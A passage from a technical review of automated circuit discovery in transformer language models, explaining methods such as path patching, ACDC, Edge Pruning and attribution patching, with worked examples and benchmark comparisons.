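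Real components are rarely exact multiples of each other, and if the relationship between X and Y is curved, the regression has a unique answer. But that answer can be wrong if Z also depends on Y in a curved way. Suppose Y equals X with negative values replaced by zero, and Z equals Y − 1 with negative values replaced by zero. For X = −1, 0, 1 and 2, Z is 0, 0, 0 and 1. A linear regression with a constant term and no penalty gives Y a weight of 2/3 and X a weight of −1/6, although X affects Z only through Y. The weight on X reduces the error left by fitting a straight line to the curved relationship between Y and Z.

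Nonlinearity can hide arrows too. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* lists "exclusive or" among the relationships on which PC fails. If Z is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, Z is unrelated to either coin alone, and a linear regression on both gives each a weight of zero. The same happens when Z is the product of two independent variables that are symmetric around zero. Products are common in transformers, which multiply queries by keys to compute attention scores.

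The penalty can delete strong connections whose effects nearly cancel. In the earlier example, C = 2A − 2B, suppose A has a variance of 1 and B equals A plus independent noise with a variance of 0.01. If the regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights, any λ of 0.04 or more deletes both arrows. At λ = 0.04, the penalty would delete a lone arrow from A only if its weight were 0.02 or less.

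Omitting a shared parent has the opposite effect and creates false arrows. Suppose a component D feeds both B and C with weight 1, and B and C each also have independent variation as large as D's. If the recordings leave out D, a regression of C on B gives a weight of 0.5, even though B has no effect on C. In the feature version of CircuitLasso, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce could act as an omitted parent. Averaging over tokens also removes information, because the regression can no longer use the fact that later positions never affect earlier ones.

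The problem would still be difficult if the noise were independent. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated 90 noisy systems of only five variables each and scored every possible graph with neural networks of the same kind that had generated the data. They did not supply the order. Even with 8,000 observations, they recovered the correct graph, or one that observation cannot distinguish from it, in only 35 of the 90 systems. The harder systems tended to have dependences close to zero.

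### What a map of strong dependencies supports

Yin and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions fail, and they do not rely on the usual guarantees. They call the regression a surrogate for the model, treat ε as the error from approximating a nonlinear calculation with a linear one, and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They want a "dependency skeleton", a sparse map of which components influence which others. They argue that a real dependence will generally produce a nonzero weight, that the penalty removes weak weights whatever their cause, and that the nonlinear version produces much the same map.

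This is a reasonable defense of using the map to choose what to examine. In the synthetic cases, about three-quarters of the edges CircuitLasso drew were real, and most of the false ones came from a single case. But the method found only 40% of true edges on average, so a researcher who deleted every edge absent from the map before running experiments would lose much of the circuit. Also, although a real dependence usually gives a nonzero weight, a nonzero weight may instead come from an omitted parent or a curved relationship.

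The feature graph for GPT-2 small contains a likely example, a link from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that it arises because the two concepts often appear in the same sentences. The penalty did not remove it, because such correlations can be strong.

Their other tests support the choice of features more than the individual arrows. When they ablated features inside GPT-2 small, their circuit performed about as well as one from SHIFT, a method that selects features by estimating the effects of interventions. To ablate edges, however, they set weights to zero in the regression and left GPT-2 small unchanged. This shows which edges matter to the regression's predictions, but GPT-2 small may not use the same ones. The final target was also the linguists' label, not the next token GPT-2 small would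 predict. The regression reached 72.8% accuracy on new sentences, compared with 69.1% under a penalty that shrank nearly all the weights to zero.

CircuitLasso does better when the fitted equation is itself the system being studied. Yin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict people's professions from features of their biographies, using data in which profession and gender were strongly linked. They ranked the features by weight, picked out by hand those that tracked gender, and set them to zero. With features from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, the classifier reached 81.5% accuracy on balanced data, against 77.1% for SHIFT, and the method took 107 seconds, against 908 for SHIFT. Each weight is a direct effect in this case because the classifier computes its answer by multiplying the features by the weights.

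Interventions can supply the variation that recordings lack when the arrows are inside the language model. Lippe, Cohen and Gavves (2021) note in *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* that observation can usually reveal whether an edge exists, except where variables are deterministic. Their method, ENCO, also uses data from interventions on every variable. They tested it on seven benchmark graphs with up to 441 variables, some of them deterministic. It averaged two errors on one graph, one error on another and none on the other five. In the chain with Y = 2X and Z = 3Y, an experimenter can hold X at 1 and set Y to 5, a combination that no prompt produces. Z then changes from 6 to 15, so it cannot depend on X alone.

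## How do interventions reduce the wiring diagram to a circuit?

Changing one component can affect the output through every connection that leaves it. To find a circuit, researchers need to know which of those connections matter. The wiring diagram lists the connections to test and the direction of each, and interventions then rule out most of them.

### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which isolates the influence of one attention head, the sender, on one receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream that the model converts into logits. The experimenter first runs the model on two prompts, an original and an alternative, and saves every activation. In a third run, on the original prompt, the experimenter replaces the sender's output with its saved output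 from the alternative prompt, holds every other head at its saved output from the original, and records what reaches the receiver. In a fourth run, also on the original prompt, the experimenter replaces only the receiver's value with the recorded one and recomputes everything after it.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route through them, but Wang and colleagues let the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute. Their "direct effect" therefore includes routes through those MLPs.

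"Interpretability in the Wild" applied the method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after the words "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "John", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits. The replacement activations came from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

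Wang and colleagues searched backward from the output. They patched the route from each head to the logits and found three heads, called name movers, that copy "John" to the output. They then looked for whatever directs these heads' attention to "John". Because of the model's wiring, a name mover in layer 9 (counting from 0) can receive signals only from the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8, so they could rule out the other heads in advance. They repeated this step until they had traced the signal back to the early layers.

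| Head type | Number | Layers | Works at | Attends mainly to | Main receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "Mary" | keys of induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "Mary" | first "Mary" | S-inhibition heads, mainly their values |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "Mary" | "went" | S-inhibition heads, mainly their values |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final "to" | second "Mary" | queries of name movers |
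| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final "to" | "John" | logits, raising "John" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final "to" | "John" | logits, lowering "John" |

Eight backup heads, which take over when someone ablates the name movers, bring the total to 26.

The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") steer attention away from "Mary", mostly by passing on where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the position information changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. Replacing the repeated name with a random one in the same positions only reduced the difference to 2.45.

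If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding a sentence with the right name raised the share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence contained the wrong name instead, the share was 0.4%.

With every head outside the circuit set to its average output, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. But the circuit is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed the same randomly chosen heads from the circuit and the full model, the two still performed alike. A search for the worst case, however, found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 logits. The analysis also left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

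### Whole paths or single edges

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the residual stream. Its output is

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)).

The four copies of x in this formula correspond to the four paths through the network. To test the path through both layers, the experimenter replaces only the last x with a value from another prompt. This leaves f₀'s direct contribution to the output unchanged.

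They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. On that account, an induction head takes its query and value directly from the tokens, and its key from a previous-token head. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means matching the full model's loss on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. It had the right heads but left out many of the paths between them. Some first-layer heads attend to the token at their own position and pass on a transformed copy of it, and adding paths through such copies raised the score to 48.6%.

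Testing every path is impossible in larger models. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths, even without separating queries, keys and values. Automated searches therefore usually test the model's 32,491 edges. This is less precise, because removing an edge removes every path that uses it. Suppose A sends a signal to B, and B sends signals to both C and the output. A set of edges cannot represent the claim that A's signal matters only when B passes it straight to the output.

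### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the backward search in an algorithm called ACDC. It takes a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with every edge in place, and list the nodes from output to input.
2. At the first node, replace the value on one incoming edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the prediction is from the full model's. If the distance has grown by less than τ, delete the edge, which means that it carries the corrupted value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.
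4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, and then move to the next node.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. It is zero when the two predictions are identical.

ACDC visits the nodes in an order set by the wiring, so by the time it reaches a node, it has already tested all of the node's outgoing edges. If it deleted them all, nothing that enters the node can affect the output, so it can delete every incoming edge too.

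The best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-built circuit, but that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction.

Other settings gave much worse results. Conmy and colleagues varied τ and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of known circuits from other edges. A score of 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5, although their method of filling gaps between thresholds can lower the scores. The docstring task is to complete the documentation of a Python function. The last two rows use small transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network with a known circuit.

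| Task | Corrupted values, KL divergence | Corrupted values, task's own measure | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Tracr, proportion of x's | – | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | – | 0.200 | 1.000 |

(The zeros column uses KL divergence for the first three tasks and the task's own measure for the Tracr networks.)

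No setting was best for every task. Corrupted values worked better than zeros on the three language tasks when KL divergence was the measure, but only zeros recovered the Tracr circuits perfectly. The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used Greater-Than's own measure, the difference in probability between right and wrong numbers. Over all thresholds, that setting scored only 0.461, so the result depended on a good choice of τ. The language scores also come from comparison with hand-built circuits that are assumed to be correct, though Conmy and colleagues warn that these probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

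On the indirect-object task, ACDC with a threshold of 0.0575 found a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 found by hand. None of the nine were negative name movers, which are heads that lower the score of the right answer. ACDC found those only at a threshold of 0.00398, where it kept 443 edges, many of them involving heads that the manual analysis had not identified.

The circuit can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests a node's incoming edges, which the wiring doesn't determine. For example, the order can matter when a node computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which equals 1 if either x or y is 1, and both are 1 on the original prompt.

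| Step | x | y | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Replace x with 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | delete the edge from x |
| Replace y with 0 as well | 0 | 0 | 0 | keep the edge from y |

If ACDC tests y first, it deletes y and keeps x. Either way, the circuit contains only one of the two causes. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this failure in a toy transformer. In a test on induction, they also found that the order in which ACDC went through a layer's heads affected the results.

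### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC judges each edge only once, given the edges it has already deleted. Bhaskar and colleagues adjust all the edges together in a method called Edge Pruning. Each edge from component j to component i has a mask z between 0 and 1, and the input to component i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is the output of j in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The sum covers only components upstream of i, so the wiring again supplies the candidates. A mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the current value and 30% of the corrupted one. Training leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the masks, to keep the KL divergence low while a penalty pushes most masks to zero. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns each mask into a decision to keep or delete.

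Each component needs its own mixture of the outputs, so Edge Pruning stores them separately instead of keeping one residual stream, and this takes more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also had difficulty deleting enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges at once.

"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" tested its circuits on new prompts, whereas earlier work had often used the same prompts to find and test a circuit. On a version of the indirect-object task with varied sentences, Edge Pruning found circuits as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly.

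The method also works on much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges, on a task of evaluating logical expressions. They found one circuit for prompts that give instructions and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each matched the full model's performance with about 1,550 edges, less than 0.04% of the total. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the edges of the smaller one, while two random sets of 1,550 edges would share fewer than one on average. Each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt, so the model probably handles both kinds in much the same way.

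Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that circuits like these face too easy a test, because corrupted activations still carry information about the task. When they replaced everything outside earlier circuits with zeros, performance fell to nearly random. Their own method, DiscoGP, trains masks on individual weights as well as edges, and sets whatever it removes to zero. It combines three goals:

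- The circuit should give the same answer as the full model.
- The model without the circuit should do no better than guessing.
- The circuit should be small.

The second goal of DiscoGP's training addresses interchangeable causes. If x and y can each produce the right answer and a circuit includes only y, the rest of the model can still produce the answer from x, and training penalizes this. Yu and colleagues report that DiscoGP's circuits perform almost perfectly by themselves and that the model performs at chance without them.

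Zero ablation also removes constant inputs that a circuit's components normally receive, so the poor results of earlier circuits under zero ablation do not prove that they contain the wrong edges. With flexible masks, training may build a working circuit instead of finding one. Conmy and colleagues tested this by shuffling a network's weights and searching the shuffled network for a circuit that matched the original network's predictions. A learned-mask method that used zeros had some success, even though the shuffled network could not perform the task.

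### Learning how to search

Each of these methods starts over for every new behavior. In MechRL, Khadka trains one neural network to do the pruning for many behaviors. The network starts with 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small, about 9% of the total, selected by a gradient-based estimate of importance. At each step it can delete 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, delete all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if circuit faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka measures faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge deleted.

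Khadka trained the network on 12 behaviors, four variants each of the indirect-object, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, and tested it on seven others. The table shows five of the ten behaviors on which Khadka compared it with ACDC, with circuit faithfulness in brackets. The last two were not part of the original training, and Khadka briefly trained the network further on each.

| Behavior | ACDC edges | MechRL edges | ACDC model runs | MechRL model runs |
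|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 1,123 (0.96) | 11,918 | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 464 (0.98) | 4,383 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 725 (0.89) | 19,940 | 2,448 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 290 (0.92) | 7,682 | 2,446 |
| Capital cities | 113 (0.72) | 650 (0.89) | 5,171 | 2,364 |

ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviors, but on the tenth, capital cities, it never reached the target of 0.9. It averaged about 8,300 runs per behavior. MechRL's run counts exclude its training, which took about 600,000 runs, and its extra training, which took about 40,000 more per behavior. Without the extra training, MechRL would need about 100 behaviors to save computation over ACDC, and with it, MechRL would never save any.

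There is good evidence that the network learned something general about pruning. Khadka trained other networks from scratch on each of the seven new behaviors, for more than twice as long as the original network's extra training, and their circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the original network's. The original network also doesn't simply follow the preselection scores. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would not appear in a circuit of the same size built from the highest-scoring edges, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviors.

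MechRL can never restore an edge that the preselection leaves out of the first 3,000. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges. Unlike the wiring, which rules out an edge only when no direct connection exists, the preselection can remove edges that the model uses.

### How hard is the search?

None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit, and there may be no fast way to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem in multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. They proved that one version of the problem is NP-complete, in which the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running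 it, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks. Approximating it is also hard, because under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class believed to be harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty partly explains why some circuits pass tests on one dataset and fail on other inputs.

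A quasi-minimal circuit is a much weaker goal and is easy to find. It works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. To find one, a researcher can list the components and remove them in order. The circuit works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at least one removal along the way must break it. A binary search finds such a removal in about 15 tests for 32,491 edges, but the resulting circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary edges. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to solve the harder problems.

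These are worst-case results, so trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs apply most directly to searches among individual neurons, including those in a transformer's MLPs, and less directly to a graph of 158 heads and layers.

### What formal verification can guarantee

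*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four levels of minimality and illustrates them with six components combined by "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The combined output always equals x₂.

| Level | Requirement, besides matching the full output | Example |
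|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one component breaks it | all six |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | v₁ |

A search that removes one component at a time deletes v₆ and then stops with five components, although v₁ alone is enough. Removing either v₂ or v₃ by itself changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though it could remove them together.

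Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of such a search produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR example violates this condition, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Language models can violate it too, because some heads make the right answer less likely. When Conmy and colleagues used an early version of ACDC to maximize the logit difference on the indirect-object task, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run.

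Requiring a circuit to work over a whole range of values can restore the condition. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most a set tolerance throughout the region. A similar construction covers a range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit. If that range includes the activations from every input in the region, and any mixture of allowed activations is also allowed, adding components can never break the circuit.

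One study compared verified circuits with circuits found by testing sample inputs on small image-recognition networks. For handwritten digits, only 19.2% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, compared with 100% of the verified ones. The verified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6, and each took about 10 minutes to find, compared with a third of a second for a sampled circuit. For small color photographs, 46.5% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, and verification took about 50 minutes per circuit.

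To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one member. The smallest set that includes a member of each group gives a minimum size for any working circuit. If that set also passes verification, it is the smallest circuit. But it may not include every cause. When either x or y is enough to produce the output, the smallest circuit includes only one of them.

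Verification doesn't yet work on state-of-the-art models, and each guarantee covers only the chosen region and tolerance. Within those limits, verification proves that no untested input would show the circuit to be wrong, which no number of sampled prompts can do.

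## How accurate are gradient-based shortcuts, and how is accuracy tested?

ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, has to run a model thousands of times to find one circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each number inside the network would change the final result.

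### Edge attribution patching

Take an edge from a sender u to a receiver v. The sender's output is z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. Patching the edge replaces z with z′ in v's input and leaves every other copy of z alone. Let L be a score for the model's answer, such as the difference in logits between the right and wrong names. For a small change, the effect on L is approximately the change multiplied by the gradient:

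L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂(input of v).

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. If the sender's output changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and the gradient at the receiver is (0.5, −3), the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × (−3) = −1. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) derived this formula by writing L as a Taylor series and keeping only the first-order term.

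One backward pass is enough because each receiver's input in a transformer is a sum of earlier outputs. A small addition to that input has the same effect whichever sender it comes from, so one gradient serves every edge into the receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and, counting queries, keys and values separately, 445 receiver inputs. The two forward passes supply the senders' outputs on both prompts, and the backward pass supplies the 445 gradients. The wiring diagram then determines which 32,491 pairs of output differences and gradients to multiply.

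Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest absolute scores and compared them with circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP matched these circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of actually patching each edge, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overestimated those effects by about a factor of two. Inaccurate scores can still identify a circuit if the important edges rank near the top. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

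### When the gradient is zero

The formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same between the clean value and the corrupted one. Suppose a component computes y = min(a, 1), where a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a changes y from 1 to 0. But y is flat at a = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP estimates no effect.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and clean values. In this example, the gradient is 1 when a is below 1 and 0 when a is above 1, so its average from 0 to 3 is 1/3. Multiplying this average by the change of −3 gives −1, the correct value.

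In practice, Hanna and colleagues use only five points. In this example they would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only the first has a nonzero gradient. The average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6, which is too small in magnitude but large enough that the edge doesn't look irrelevant.

Averaging also makes it possible to score edges by KL divergence. The clean model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is zero for every edge. EAP would therefore score every edge zero, but the gradients at the intermediate points are not zero.

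The calculation for min(a, 1) is exact, given enough points, because only a changes. To save time, EAP-IG instead blends the two prompts at the input. This changes every component together, so the average may not equal the effect of patching one edge. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but they correlated better with those effects, above 0.8 on all six tasks tested in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG was also better at identifying the top few dozen edges.

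The resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, but the size of the improvement varied:

- On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained no complete path from input to output, so nothing remained after the researchers removed the dead ends. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP.
- On naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuit faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every size.
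- On indirect objects, both methods leveled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

### Errors from the rest of the network

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied attribution patching of whole components, which uses the same approximation as EAP, and traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The largest term the approximation omits is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component's output and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes. For example, if y = a² and a changes from 3 to 0, the gradient alone gives an estimated change in y of −18. The omitted term is +9, and adding it gives the true change of −9.

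The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is a poor estimate of this term. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network differed from this local curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%. One extra backward pass gives the network-wide term directly.

The error was averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. The fact-recall prompts were corrupted by putting a random token in one position.

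| Model and task | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

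The integrated gradients in this table follow a separate path for each attention head, which would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on the 8-billion-parameter model. The correction works very well on indirect objects in two of the three models but helps little with facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step reduced accuracy because the change in activation was too large for the approximation. The correction would also not help with min(a, 1) in one step, since the curvature at a = 3 is zero too.

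Zhang and Wang also use the size of the omitted term, divided by the original estimate, as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. In GPT-2 small, one attention head from the known indirect-object circuit had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. This head was flagged, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

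Other methods change the rule for passing importance through the network. RelP replaces gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing a prediction's score among the components that contributed to it. Contextual decomposition needs no gradients. It splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through each component, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their toolkit includes 13 methods for finding circuits, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default.

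### Networks with known circuits

Agreement with real patching shows how good an approximation is, but not whether the resulting circuit is right. Testing that requires a network whose circuit is known in advance.

One way to get such a network is to compile it from a program, as *Tracr* (2023) does. For example, to compute the proportion of x's in a text so far, one MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The circuit is known with certainty, but the weights don't resemble those that training produces, and *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

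*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small "semi-synthetic" transformers, each trained to implement a chosen circuit, usually one from Tracr. Training rewards the network when swapping a circuit component's value between two inputs changes the output as the same swap would in the chosen circuit, and penalizes it when components outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights are more realistic than compiled ones, but each network still runs only one small algorithm.

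Researchers score methods on these networks in two main ways. Structural Hamming distance counts missed and wrongly added edges, so it requires a definite circuit. An ROC curve uses the full ranking of edges, plotting the share of true edges kept against the share of false edges kept as the cutoff varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if the true edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and the false ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is about 0.83.

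Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 InterpBench tasks. On those tasks, EAP-IG made fewer errors than EAP, and about three-quarters of each method's errors were missed edges.

The ranking of methods can depend on which known circuits researchers use to test them. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, report that ACDC's average ROC area was 0.596 in its original tests, which combined Tracr networks with hand-built circuits. This was lower than the 0.692 for subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's components. On InterpBench's networks, however, ACDC did substantially better than subnetwork probing and was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG.

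### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* compares methods on ordinary language models as well as one InterpBench-style network trained on indirect objects. For the ordinary models it has no true circuit to compare against, so it measures circuit faithfulness, f, at sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It combines these measurements into two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, and it can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out opposing components may favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does.
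- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. It penalizes a circuit for performing better than the model as well as for performing worse.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a private test set from a competition built on MIB. The scores cover 11 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns of the table below show averages of these scores.

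| Method | ROC area, known circuit | Mean CMD | Mean CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 | – |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.30 |

EAP-IG has a clear advantage on CPR but not on CMD. Small differences in CMD are also a poor guide to how well methods find small circuits, because the score is an area and circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range of circuit sizes. A method whose circuits failed completely at 1% and worked perfectly from 2% upward would score about 0.015, which would look excellent. In GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 edges, several times the size of some proposed circuits.

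Surprisingly, real patching of each edge, which EAP only approximates, did worse than random on the network with a known circuit, with an ROC area of 0.28. It was still among the best methods on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02. *MIB* suggests two reasons for the poor result. The researchers used fewer examples because real patching is slow, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. For example, if either of two inputs is enough to produce an answer, removing just one has no effect, so both score zero even when measured perfectly.

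Three teams entered the competition's circuit track, and two of them improved on these baselines in some cases by combining or filtering scores. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP with those from Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another team recomputed EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. In the results Arad and colleagues list, this method's CMD equaled or beat the best baseline's in four of nine combinations of model and task. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, its CMD was worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

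### A circuit for animacy

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied EAP-IG to four open models to find out whether a circuit explains why a model predicts a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". They scored each model by its average logit for over 400 nouns for people minus its average logit for a similar number of inanimate nouns. The score had to be positive for the first kind of sentence and negative for the second. The models met both conditions on 45% to 50% of 9,532 sentence pairs, where guessing would give 25%, and the study used only the successful pairs.

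Punzo and colleagues ranked the edges on 500 pairs, tried circuits of increasing size, and chose the smallest with a circuit faithfulness of at least 0.85 on the remaining pairs. They counted a head's query, key and value inputs from the same sender as one edge. The percentages for the first three models below come from the earlier edge-counting formula.

| Model | Edges in circuit | Share of all edges | Circuit faithfulness |
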